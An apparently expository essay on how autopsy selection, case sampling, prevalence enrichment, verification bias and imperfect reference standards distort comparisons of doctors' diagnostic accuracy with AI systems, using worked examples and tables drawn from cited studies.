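Deaths without an autopsy lead researchers to overestimate doctors' sensitivity. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and doctors diagnose 70 of them. Autopsies find 3 of the 30 they missed. Researchers now know of 73 cases and calculate a sensitivity of 70/73, or 96%. The true sensitivity is 70%, but the calculation leaves out the 27 patients whose disease was never found.

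Shojania, Burton and colleagues, in *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates*, estimated the size of this effect for three diseases. Their worked example is a study of aortic dissection in which doctors had diagnosed 77 cases and autopsies had revealed six more. The apparent sensitivity is 77/83, or 93%. The hospital examined 14% of deaths, so if missed cases were equally common among the other deaths, the total number missed would be

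6 / 0.14 ≈ 43.

But doctors probably chose patients who were more likely to have a missed disease. According to the 2003 model, a hospital like this would find major errors in 26% of autopsies at its actual autopsy rate and in 10% if it examined everyone. The researchers reduced the 43 in the same proportion:

43 × 0.10 / 0.26 ≈ 16.5, so sensitivity ≈ 77 / (77 + 16.5) ≈ 82%.

The sensitivity depends heavily on how well doctors choose which cases to send for autopsy. It would be 77/120, or 64%, if they chose at random, and would stay at 93% if they sent every missed case.

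| Disease | Known cases | First found after death | Apparent sensitivity | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active tuberculosis | 3,102 | 120 | 96% | 83% |
| Aortic dissection | 43 | 6 | 86% | 74% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) | 2,454 | 61 | 97% | 91% or 94% |

The paper's figure for pulmonary embolism is 91% in the abstract and 94% in the discussion. Its figures for tuberculosis are also inconsistent. The low end of its plausible range, 42% to 91%, assumes an autopsy rate of 3%, but a later passage gives 68% for the same rate. The correction factor implied by the main estimate also gives 68%, while omitting the correction for selection gives about 43%. The low end therefore appears too low, although 68% would still be far below the apparent 96%.

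These corrections apply a ratio for major errors in general to single diseases, whose ratios may differ from the average. The other simplifications make the doctors look more accurate. Shojania and colleagues counted every diagnosis made during life as correct, ignored patients whose disease was missed and who died at home or in another hospital, and counted a diagnosis as made no matter how late it came. They consider autopsy rates of 10% or less too low to assess diagnosis reliably, and most hospitals are in that range. In a Louisiana survey they cite, 63% of hospitals had performed no autopsies in a year.

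Selection can distort specificity as well. In another of Saracci's examples, doctors have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% for cancer. Pathologists examine everyone who died with a diagnosis of cancer but only one in three of the others. This leaves out most of the missed cancers and most of the patients whom doctors correctly cleared, so sensitivity appears to be 96% and specificity 87%.

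### Can doctors predict which autopsies will surprise them?

Doctors have long dismissed the high error rates found at autopsy by saying that they send only puzzling cases for autopsy. Shojania argues that they overestimate their ability to pick those cases. If he is right, the error rate among autopsied patients is close to the rate among all deaths, and the extrapolation to 244 errors is not far off.

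The 2002 report lists seven studies on whether doctors can predict which autopsies will reveal errors, and their results conflict. In Boston, doctors' predictions of whether an autopsy would find something unexpected were not significantly related to what it found. In Edinburgh, errors were as common in cases where doctors considered an autopsy unnecessary as in those where they considered it necessary, though doctors who were confident of a diagnosis made fewer errors. The clearest evidence that doctors can predict errors comes from Leiden in the Netherlands, where doctors sorted 289 cases by how sure they were of the diagnosis. The major error rate was 4% for the 185 certain cases, 15% for the 54 probable ones and 46% for the 50 uncertain ones.

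If those rates held for all 289 patients, there would have been about 39 major errors, a rate of 13%. A hospital that examined only the 50 uncertain cases would have reported 46%. The Leiden data need some caution, because the same report gives a major error rate of 41% for 133 autopsies there. No mixture of these three groups could produce that rate, so the two sets of figures must count different things.

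Confidence in a diagnosis did not guarantee that it was correct elsewhere. Autopsies contradicted 16% of high-confidence diagnoses in a study of 75 hospitals in England and Wales, and failed to confirm 25% of "certain" diagnoses in Scotland. In Sweden, they revealed major discrepancies in 34% of patients over 70 whose diagnoses had been considered confident.

The reviewers describe doctors' ability to predict errors as "little to no" in one article and "only a modest ability" in another. The second description fits their own model better, which has 12 errors in the 50 autopsied patients (24%) and 72 in the other 950 (under 8%). If doctors had no ability to predict errors, the two rates would be equal, unless hospitals with few autopsies differ in some other way that the model missed. Most likely, doctors can pick out a group of deaths with a high risk of error but can't be sure that the rest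 are free of error.

### How far to trust the adjustment

The estimates for autopsy rates of 5% and 100% are both at the edge of the data. Only one series had an autopsy rate below 12%, from a Baltimore nursing home that autopsied 3.5% of its dead (34 people) and found major errors in 47% of them. Zurich University Hospital autopsied 89% of the medical patients who died there in 1992 and found major errors in 14 of 100 autopsies, with an interval of 8% to 23%. The estimate of 8.4% for American hospitals in 2000 falls barely within that interval. The AHRQ emergency department review cited the same 8.4% in defense of its death estimate.

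The autopsy rate is also a crude measure of selection. Two hospitals may both autopsy 10% of deaths, one because its doctors request autopsies only for puzzling cases and the other because most families refuse. *Discrepancies between clinical diagnosis and hospital autopsy* notes that German hospitals need consent from the patient or the relatives. Refusals could leave a fairly ordinary sample of deaths, but the model treats it the same as a sample of the hardest cases.

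Comparisons between hospitals give conflicting evidence about how much selection matters. Shojania and colleagues cite three intensive care units that autopsied 8%, 53% and 93% of deaths and found important missed diagnoses in 39%, 32% and 26% of those autopsies. The error rate fell as the autopsy rate rose, but by less than their model predicts. Given 39% at the first unit, the model implies about 18% at the last. The units were in Britain, France and Belgium, so other differences between them could explain the result.

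*Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?* (Wittschieber, Klauschen and colleagues, 2012) compared 300 autopsies from East Berlin with 300 from West Berlin, all from 1988. University hospitals autopsied 96.6% of deaths in the East and 44.5% in the West, yet the rates of discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnoses did not differ significantly. This could mean that the choice of which patients to autopsy had little effect on those rates. But the West Berlin patients were ten years older on average, and the two health systems were different, so these differences may have hidden an effect.

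### Autopsies since 2000

Newer autopsy series still show missed diagnoses, but their error rates vary too much to give a current figure. Wittschieber and colleagues also sampled Berlin autopsies from 2008. *Are Autopsy Findings Still Relevant to the Management of Critically Ill Patients* covers an intensive care unit in Dublin, and *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings in intensive care unit* (Rusu, Lavis and colleagues, 2021) covers one in Brussels. *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* (Khaba, Maaga and Kgokong, 2026) covers a South African hospital.

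| Series | Autopsies | Autopsy rate | Class I errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 2008 | 300, sampled from 390 | 20.1% in university hospitals, 5.3% in community hospitals | 10.7% |
| Dublin intensive care, 2006–2011 | 207 | 33% | 2.4% |
| Brussels intensive care, 2016–2018 | 437 | 53% | 2.3% |
| South Africa, 2013–2018 | 267 | Not reported | 16.9% |

The Brussels series is probably the least selective, because the unit requests an autopsy for every patient who dies unless the family objects. Its overall rate of major errors was 10.1%, close to the 8.4% that the 2003 model predicts for a hospital that autopsies everyone. Only ten patients had class I errors, a rate of 2.3% with an exact 95% interval of roughly 1% to 4%. The class I rate was 6% in a series from the same hospital in 2004–2005, when the autopsy rate was about 20 percentage points lower. By the AHRQ model, a 20-point rise would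 reduce 6% only to about 5%, so most of the drop has some other cause. Better diagnosis could explain it, and so could the way errors were judged, since an intensive care doctor compared the diagnoses with the autopsy findings in Brussels, while two pathologists did so in Berlin.

In Dublin, the patients who had autopsies resembled the others in admission diagnosis and in where they had come from. This is reassuring, but doctors decide on an autopsy after the death, when they may have much more doubt about one patient than about another with the same admission diagnosis.

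The class I rate in Berlin fell from 25.8% in 1988 to 10.7% in 2008, but some of the improvement may come from a change in which patients were autopsied. About a quarter of the patients autopsied in East Berlin in 1988 had come from intensive care, compared with two thirds of all autopsied patients in 2008. Wittschieber and colleagues found that discrepancies were especially common among patients outside intensive care in community hospitals, and by 2008 pathologists were examining few such patients.

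The South African rate depends on the denominator. Khaba and colleagues found 51 major discrepancies and divided them by all 267 autopsies to get 19.1%. They also report that 154 autopsies met their inclusion criteria, and dividing by 154 gives 33%. Small series are even less informative. PSNet, AHRQ's patient safety website, summarizes one in which 4 of 32 patients who died soon after entering intensive care with sepsis had class I errors, a rate of 12.5% with an exact confidence interval from 3.5% to 29%.

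### From the dead to the living

Even a hospital that autopsied every patient who died would not know how often its doctors misdiagnose patients. Suppose the hospital with 1,000 deaths treated 20,000 people that year. Its 84 major errors are 0.42% of all patients, but that count leaves out every missed diagnosis among the 19,000 who survived. Dividing by deaths instead gives 8.4%, but that rate covers only patients who were sick enough to die. Neither figure is comparable with a program's error rate on a set of test cases.

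AHRQ concluded that the right denominator is everyone who received care. It looked for studies that followed whole groups of patients, including survivors, but found suitable ones for only five diseases. The 2002 report's estimates of sensitivity are 96–98% for heart attacks, 87–97% for pulmonary embolism, about 98% for appendicitis, 45–90% for aortic dissection and 39–96% for tuberculosis. For appendicitis, the figure falls to about 90% if only the first doctor's assessment counts. A program that reads an admission note should be compared with the doctor who wrote it, but autopsy studies also count diagnoses that doctors reached later, at any point before the patient died.

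A hospital can get a trustworthy error rate for its deaths by examining a random sample of them. Saracci recommends a moderate-sized random sample over a large biased one, with a record of which families refused and why. If the true major error rate is 8.4%, 200 randomly chosen autopsies would usually give a figure between about 5% and 12%. Thousands of autopsies on doctors' most puzzling cases could give a very precise but wrong figure of 24%.

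For researchers building a test, autopsy data are most useful for showing what doctors overlook. In Brussels, the class I errors included pulmonary embolism, heart attacks, perforated stomachs and invasive aspergillosis, a fungal infection. A test built from cases diagnosed during life will contain too few patients whose disease went unrecognized, and may label some of them as healthy.

Such labels can hide a program's advantage. In the example of the 100 patients with a disease, doctors found 70 and autopsies found three more. Suppose a program finds 70 of those 73 known cases and 20 of the 27 that nobody discovered. It has found 90 patients, while the doctors found 70. But when the program is scored against the medical records, its sensitivity is 96%, the same as the doctors', and the 20 extra patients count as false alarms.

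## Choosing cases that match the work the claim is about

A comparison between doctors and a program can mislead even when both answer the same cases, because those cases may differ from the ones the claim is about. Autopsies can suggest which overlooked diseases to include, but the proportion of cases with each disease has to come from the work the claim is about.

### Sampling from the right population

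A researcher starts by writing down the target population: which patients, in what kind of hospital, over what period, and at what point in their care. For the pneumonia claim, that population is adults who arrive at an emergency department with a cough. Limiting it to patients with pneumonia would be wrong, because the physician looking at the X-ray doesn't yet know who has it.

The researcher then takes every eligible patient in order of arrival, which gives a consecutive sample, or draws patients at random from a complete list. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), written for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, accepts consecutive cases from each participating site. Either method stops researchers from picking cases they like. Someone who takes pneumonia cases from a teaching collection will probably choose clear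 ones, which would raise the scores of both the AI and the experts, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Researchers need to record why each eligible patient drops out. *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies* (Gallas, Chen and colleagues) describes DMIST, a trial of mammograms (breast X-rays) that enrolled 49,528 women and obtained all the relevant information for 42,760, so about one in seven is missing. Such losses bias a test if they depend on how difficult the case is, for instance if cases with blurred images or uncertain diagnoses are more likely to be missing. The FDA recommends comparing the patients in the test with the target population, which would reveal some of the resulting differences.

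Finally, the researcher sorts the cases by difficulty before anyone answers them, using features such as the tumor's size and type or the patient's other illnesses. The doctors' mistakes are a poor guide to difficulty. Suppose doctors miss 10% of cases through random lapses of attention. On a test made up of the cases they missed, their original answers would score 0%, even though those cases are no harder than the rest. Adding cases based on the software's performance could bias the result in the same way, and the FDA advises against it.

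### Adding rare or hard cases, and reweighting

A consecutive sample is often too expensive when the disease is rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, so a test with 100 cancers would need roughly 25,000 to 33,000 mammograms. Even DMIST found only 165 cancers among 19,897 women with dense breasts. Researchers therefore enrich the sample by adding patients who have the disease or cases that are unusually hard. The FDA allows both and calls enrichment with hard cases a stress test.

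An invented example shows how enrichment changes the comparison. Physicians diagnose 95% of typical cases and 40% of atypical ones correctly, while an AI system gets 92% and 75%. If a share q of the cases is atypical, then

physicians' accuracy = 0.95(1 − q) + 0.40q = 0.95 − 0.55q

AI's accuracy = 0.92(1 − q) + 0.75q = 0.92 − 0.17q

AI's lead = −0.03 + 0.38q.

| Share of atypical cases | Physicians | AI | AI's lead |
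|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5% | 83.5% | +16.0 points |
| 10% | 89.5% | 90.3% | +0.8 points |
| 3% | 93.4% | 91.5% | −1.9 points |

The lead is zero when q = 0.03 / 0.38, or about 7.9%. The AI is ahead in any clinic where atypical cases are more common than that, and the physicians are ahead everywhere else.

Researchers whose test set was half typical and half atypical cases can still estimate accuracy for a clinic where only 3% of cases are atypical. They calculate accuracy separately for each group, then take a weighted average, with 97% of the weight on typical cases and 3% on atypical ones. This is equivalent to weighting each typical case by 0.97 / 0.5 = 1.94 and each atypical case by 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.06.

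Reweighting is easy to calculate, but the result can depend on very few cases. With 100 cases of each kind, one more correct answer on a typical case raises the reweighted score by 0.97 points, and one on an atypical case raises it by 0.03. The physicians' lead of 1.9 points therefore equals about two typical cases. Enrichment gives a more precise result for atypical patients, but a precise overall result also requires many more typical cases. With 1,000 typical cases, each would count for about a tenth of a point.

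Reweighting also requires an estimate of q from outside the enriched test, such as from a consecutive sample. If q is known only to lie between 5% and 12%, the AI's lead could be anywhere from −1.1 to +1.6 points, so the study should report the crossover point, the value of q at which the AI and the experts tie. The atypical cases must also represent the clinic's atypical patients fairly, not just the strangest of them. A set made up entirely of puzzling cases, such as the New England Journal of Medicine cases in Microsoft's study, can't be reweighted because it has no typical cases.

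### The case for testing on hard cases

One argument for the half-and-half test is that doctors need no help with easy cases, so the hard ones are what matter. This is a good reason to run a stress test, and the FDA encourages such tests because they show how software performs in important subgroups and need fewer cases. But it warns that software that helps most with difficult cases will look more useful in a stress test than in ordinary work.

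Whether an advantage on hard cases helps patients depends on how a hospital would use the AI. If the AI replaced the physicians for 1,000 patients, 30 of them atypical, it would get 10 or 11 more of the atypical cases right and 29 fewer of the typical ones. That could still benefit patients overall if atypical cases are more dangerous to miss, but each would have to matter about 2.8 times as much as a typical case for the gains to equal the losses.

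Sending only the hard cases to the AI would be a better plan, but somebody has to recognize them first. Suppose physicians refer half of the atypical patients and, by mistake, 5% of the typical ones. If the referred patients are no harder or easier to diagnose than others of their kind, then for every 1,000 patients the AI gets about five more atypical cases right and one or two fewer typical ones, a net gain of nearly four correct diagnoses. The Leiden autopsy data suggest that physicians can recognize many hard cases, but not all.

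So the reply supports the narrower claim that the AI beats physicians on atypical cases. To claim that it would help physicians in practice, researchers would also have to test the referral step on a sample that includes ordinary patients.

### Healthy patients and false alarms

A test in which everyone is sick can't measure false alarms. A program that answered "disease" every time would get a perfect score.

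The omission matters most for rare diseases. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people have a disease, and a program has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It finds 90 of the 100 sick people and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Of its 1,080 positive results,

90 / 1,080 ≈ 8%

are true. A test with only the 100 sick people would include the 90 correct results and none of the 990 false ones.

*From Anatomy to Pathology* (2026) shows why it helps to include healthy cases in a test. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on 92 ultrasound images, 34 of which showed no disease. The model wrongly reported disease in 19 of those 34, and in 16 when it had more information about the image. Testing only the 58 images with disease would have missed these errors.

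Adding healthy people in the wrong proportion still distorts the share of positive results that are true. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, assembled 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. The radiologists who first screened these women had recalled 238 for further tests, and 232 of those (97%) had cancer. If four women in 1,000 had cancer, only about 13% of recalls would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

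### Accuracy depends on the kind of patient

Sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups because the sick people in one group may have more obvious disease than those in another, and the healthy people may look more or less sick. In principle, changing only the proportions of sick and healthy people affects neither measure.

Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in 1978. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, they observed that a study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it covers too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. They didn't use the name "spectrum bias", but it came from their discussion of the patient "spectrum". *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* adds that the differences they observed included disease severity and location.

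Many researchers now prefer the term "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias" because the variation in accuracy is real. The physicians in the example above do get 95% of typical cases right and 40% of atypical ones. Bias arises when someone presents either figure, or an arbitrary mixture of the two, as the physicians' general accuracy.

The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites an analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies that included patients with symptoms than in other studies. The measure was presumably some kind of odds ratio, since a percentage could hardly differ that much.

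The choice of people without the disease also affects measured performance. Gallas and colleagues had radiologists read two sets of digital mammograms, each with about 26% cancers. In one set, most of the women without cancer had mammograms that had looked normal at first screening. In the other, nearly all the women without cancer had mammograms that had prompted requests for further tests. The radiologists' specificity was 59% on the first set and 41% on the second. Testing pneumonia detection on healthy volunteers instead of people with bronchitis would similarly make false alarms look rarer than they are in an emergency department.

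### Readers change their behavior when disease is common

Enrichment can also change how people judge a case. Radiologists who find cancer in half the mammograms they read may start to flag images they would normally clear. The FDA calls this context bias.

Three mammography studies compared readings in ordinary screening with readings of a set enriched with cancers. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 test cases to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancers made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 in one session. Gallas and colleagues reused images from the DMIST screening trial, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had three radiologists reread 758 mammograms.

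| Study | Reading | Share with cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Normal workload | About 1% | 70% | 80% |
| | Test session | 50% | 88% | 73% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Original screening | Ordinary screening level | 61% | 98% |
| | Test session | 50% | 81% | 67% |
| Gallas and colleagues, digital images | Original trial | 0.8% | 57% | 91% |
| | Test session | 10.6% | 68% | 61% |
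| | Test session | 26.6% | 72% | 59% |
| | Test session | 45.6% | 75% | 53% |

In all three studies, readers found more cancers and raised more false alarms in the enriched sets, although the increase in false alarms in the Evans study could be due to chance. Readers seem to have lowered their threshold for flagging an image rather than become more skilled. Gallas and colleagues also measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a random patient with cancer than to a random patient without it. The AUC doesn't depend on the reader's threshold, and it barely changed across the three test sessions in the table (0.70, 0.72 and 0.71).

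It is harder to establish how much of the change comes from prevalence. Specificity fell by eight points between the lowest and highest prevalence in the Gallas test sessions, but by 30 points between the original trial and the first of those sessions. Radiologists in the test sessions lacked the earlier mammograms that the trial's radiologists could consult, the images had been processed differently, and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. The Evans study is the best controlled, because radiologists from the same practice read the same images, but it too compares a clinic with a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they think the patients are real.

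Willis (2012) found evidence of the effect outside the laboratory, in a study of junior doctors interpreting X-rays. He concluded that sensitivity and specificity may change with prevalence, most plausibly because doctors adjust their threshold in response to earlier results. Readers therefore probably respond to prevalence, but nobody can predict how much they will do so for a new test.

A program that judges each case separately, at a fixed threshold, does not respond in this way, so enrichment can change the human baseline and leave the AI's score alone. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues report enough data to work out the consequences. Their AI system used a threshold set in advance for ordinary screening. Counting a mammogram as flagged if either of two radiologists flagged it, accuracy was as follows:

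| | On the 758 mammograms | Reweighted to 4 cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Radiologists in original screening | 79.6% | 95.4% |
| Radiologists in the test session | 75.3% | 66.8% |

On the same mammograms, the AI leads the original readings by 2.9 points and the test-session readings by 7.1 points. After reweighting, the leads are 0.5 and 29 points. Reweighting corrects the proportions of the cases, but here it gives almost all the weight to healthy women, whom the test-session readers flagged far too often. Some of the gap between the two baselines may come from using different radiologists, or from the patient histories that only the original radiologists had.

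The surest remedy is to mix test cases into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did, though few hospitals would find this easy. If the patients' doctors recorded a judgement at the time, researchers can report it alongside the test readings, as Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did. They can also report the AUC, which is less affected by prevalence, along with sensitivity and specificity, which describe what readers decided.

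### Cases that a program can answer without the evidence

A set of cases can match the target population perfectly and still be a bad test if a program can get the answers without doing the work being tested. The answers may be in its training data, or the wording of the questions may reveal them.

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote the questions from radiologists' reports without using the images. On a sample of 200 cases, Google's MedGemma model got 83.84% right, against 77.27% for the best of three human readers. The paper called this the first time AI had consistently exceeded experts at interpreting chest X-rays.

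Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, then trained a small language model that can't process images on 100,000 of the questions with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it outscored the leading models that were given the X-rays. The paper reports that the model also beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The human baseline for that result is weak. Asadi and colleagues don't describe a new test of radiologists, so their baseline presumably comes from Pal and colleagues, whose three readers were residents (doctors still in training). The residents averaged 70.9%, with scores of 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27%, on a small sample, while the text-only model answered the full test sets. The model had also been trained on 100,000 similar questions. The result therefore doesn't show that the model has more expertise than radiologists.

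If a model can outscore the residents without seeing an X-ray, a high score on the test isn't evidence of skill at reading X-rays. MedGemma may well have used the images, but its win over the residents can't show that it did.

Models can also do well without images when nobody has trained them on the test. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 six other sets of visual questions without the images, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. This figure needs to be corrected for guessing, because a model that normally scores 80% on yes-or-no questions would keep 62.5% of that accuracy by answering at random. Some success without the image is also legitimate, because a patient's age and symptoms make some diagnoses more likely.

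A researcher can check for guessable cases by running the program without the image, scan or test result it is supposed to interpret. The prompt's wording should stay the same, because GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Some human readers could also answer without the image, which would show how much an expert can infer from the text alone.

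*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a further check, swapping the X-ray for another patient's. If the new X-ray shows the opposite finding but the program's answer stays the same, the program probably wasn't relying on the image for that answer.

Removing every question that a model guesses correctly would give human readers an unfair advantage, because it leaves the questions that the model guesses wrong. Asadi and colleagues deleted any question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which cut a microscopy test from 1,042 questions to 240. With five options per question, at least one of three models guessing at random would be right on about 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so many deleted questions may have been sound. On the remaining 240, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected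 from chance. Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned sets only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. For a comparison with people, it would be fairer to screen the questions with a model that isn't being compared.

Leaked answers are harder to detect, so it is better to prevent leaks by using cases that are newer than the program's training data and have never been public. Even a private set becomes a less reliable test if developers keep testing on it and adjusting the program to improve the score. For tests that companies want to reuse, the FDA recommends drawing cases at random from a larger collection that keeps growing, limiting how often each case can appear, and logging every use. Developers should see only summary results, and each new study should have new readers.

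## Deciding which answer counts as correct

Every reference standard, the set of answers counted as correct, is sometimes wrong, and its errors rarely affect the experts' and the AI's scores equally. Suppose the radiologists who set the answers overlook the same faint pneumonias as the radiologists taking the test. The test-takers then get credit for their misses, and a program that spots those pneumonias loses points.

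### What each reference standard can get wrong

| Reference standard | Main strength | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue diagnosis (a pathologist examines a biopsy or a removed organ) | Direct evidence that neither side had | The needle can miss the tumor, pathologists can disagree, and healthy-looking patients rarely have a biopsy |
| Follow-up | Covers patients whom nobody would operate on | A disease can clear up unnoticed or begin after the test, and some patients disappear |
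| Discharge diagnosis | Exists for nearly every hospital patient | The doctors who write it know the earlier diagnosis and may simply repeat it |
| Answer to a published case | Extensive tests usually support it | It depends on one team's account, and the program may have seen it in training |
| Expert panel | Works where no definitive test exists | The panel can share the readers' blind spots |

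An autopsy is also a tissue diagnosis, with the selection problems described earlier.

Researchers can combine these standards. In the testable version of the pneumonia claim, a panel of three radiologists used follow-up scans. This is better than having the panel reread only the first X-ray, because a later scan can reveal a pneumonia that was too faint to see at first. But it may also show one that began after the first visit, and if a patient recovers without another scan, the panel has little evidence to use.

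### Patients who never get the definitive test

Verification bias arises when earlier test results influence which patients get the definitive test. For example, doctors recommend a prostate biopsy to men whose blood level of the protein PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that researchers therefore have little information about cancer in men below the threshold. As with autopsies, using only the men who had a biopsy makes the PSA test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low.

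AI studies have the same problem. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid lumps, found that verification bias was the most common bias in the studies it covered, because tissue diagnoses generally existed only for lumps that surgeons had removed. According to the review, results for AI systems trained and tested on patients who had this surgery are probably too optimistic.

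When a study compares doctors with a program, verification bias favors whichever side decided who got a biopsy. Suppose 100 people have a cancer. The doctors and the program each flag 80 of them, so both have a sensitivity of 80%, but the doctors cleared 15 of the people the program flagged. If only the people flagged by the doctors get biopsies, the study will count only 80 cancers. The doctors will appear to have found all of them, and the program only 65, or 81%.

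Biopsying everyone either side flagged would reveal 95 cancers and restore the tie, at 80/95 = 84% each. To get from 84% to the true 80%, researchers also need to biopsy a random sample of the people both sides cleared. They can then use the number of cancers in that sample to estimate how many both sides missed, but the estimate is unreliable if the sample contains only one or two cancers.

Doctors can't always justify an invasive test for people who seem healthy, so many studies use a weaker reference for them. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes PIOPED, a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels that served as the gold standard. The researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* is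 a study of needle samples from the breast in which patients had a tissue diagnosis only if a combined examination was positive. The others had follow-up imaging, and the researchers lost track of 191.

Sources disagree about the effect of using two references. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* says the bias can go in either direction. The second view seems safer, because follow-up can make a normal scan look correct by missing a clot that dissolved by itself, or make it look wrong by catching a clot that formed after the scan.

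### A reference that includes the reader's own judgement

Incorporation bias arises when the reference standard uses the judgement under test. A discharge diagnosis has this problem if the ward doctors relied on the emergency physician's opinion. *QUADAS-C* (Yang, Mallett and colleagues), a checklist for studies that compare diagnostic tests, includes a check that the reference standard does not incorporate either test.

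Even one vote on a panel makes a difference. Suppose three experts each judge 85% of yes-or-no cases correctly, make their mistakes independently, and settle each case by majority vote. The panel is right when at least two of them are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 93.9%.

A fourth expert of equal skill, who is not on the panel, agrees with it when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.939 + 0.15 × 0.061 ≈ 80.7%.

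A panel member disagrees with the majority only when the other two both reach the opposite answer:

0.85 × 0.15² + 0.15 × 0.85² ≈ 12.8%, so the member agrees 87.2% of the time.

If the readers sit on the panel, they therefore gain 6.5 points over an equally accurate program.

### When the doctors repeat the reference's mistakes

Keeping the readers off the panel doesn't solve the problem if the panel members tend to make the same mistakes. Consider 1,000 yes-or-no cases and a reference that is right on 900 of them. An AI system is truly 95% accurate, and its errors are independent of the reference's, so it is right on 95% of the cases the reference gets right and 95% of the cases it gets wrong. Physicians are truly 88% accurate, so they make 120 mistakes. Of these, 80 are among the 100 cases the reference also gets wrong, and 40 are among the 900 it gets right.

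| | Reference right (900 cases) | Reference wrong (100 cases) | Truly correct | Agrees with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 855 right, 45 wrong | 95 right, 5 wrong | 950 (95%) | 855 + 5 = 860 (86%) |
| Physicians | 860 right, 40 wrong | 20 right, 80 wrong | 880 (88%) | 860 + 80 = 940 (94%) |

The AI is seven points ahead but appears to be eight points behind.

Each time the reference is wrong, a side that repeats the mistake gains a point it didn't earn, and a side that avoids it loses a point it did earn. Let a be a side's true accuracy, r the accuracy of the reference, and s the share of the reference's mistakes that the side repeats. Then

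agreement = a + (1 − r)(2s − 1)

and

AI's measured lead = AI's true lead + 2(1 − r)(s for the AI − s for the physicians).

Here the second line gives 7 + 20 × (0.05 − 0.80) = −8 points. The two sides would appear tied if the physicians repeated 40% of the reference's mistakes. If errors on both sides were independent, the AI would still lead by 5.6 points.

The formula also implies that the measured lead can differ from the true one by at most 2(1 − r), which is 20 points for a reference that is 90% accurate. To confirm that a measured five-point lead is real, a researcher needs a reference that is more than 97.5% accurate, or evidence about which side makes the same errors as the reference. A score higher than the reference's own accuracy is a warning sign. A perfect reader would agree with this reference on only 90% of cases, so the physicians' 94% shows that they share at least some of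 its errors.

An AI has the opposite advantage when the panel that wrote the reference answers also labeled its training data. Suppose such an AI is truly 88% accurate but has learned to repeat 90 of the reference's 100 mistakes. It agrees with the reference on 870 + 90 = 960 of 1,000 cases. Physicians from elsewhere who are 92% accurate, with independent errors, agree on 828 + 8 = 836. The AI appears to lead by more than 12 points, although its true accuracy is four points lower.

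These examples are invented, but the effect is well known. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, accuracy commonly looks too low when a classifier's errors are independent of the reference's and too high when the two are strongly correlated. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the example of a reference test that finds only half of all typhoid cases. If a new test has a true sensitivity of 80%, its measured sensitivity is also 80% when its errors are independent of the reference test's, but 96% when the two tests have a correlation of 0.4 among people with typhoid.

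### Better evidence and outside panels

The best protection is evidence that neither the AI nor the experts had, such as a biopsy or a later scan when both saw only the first X-ray. This evidence is usually more accurate, and its errors are also less likely to match those of the AI or the experts. For example, a rib can hide a tumor on an X-ray, but a pathologist who misreads a tissue sample does so for other reasons.

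When a panel has to decide the correct answers, it should not include any of the readers being tested, and its members should reach their verdicts without seeing the readers' or the AI's answers. They should also have more information than the readers had, because outside radiologists who see only the same X-ray may repeat most of the readers' mistakes.

Statistical corrections don't reliably make up for an imperfect reference standard. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated several correction methods, and all of them performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were correlated. The methods were not designed for correlated errors, which are usual when doctors judge other doctors.

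### Correcting the answer key

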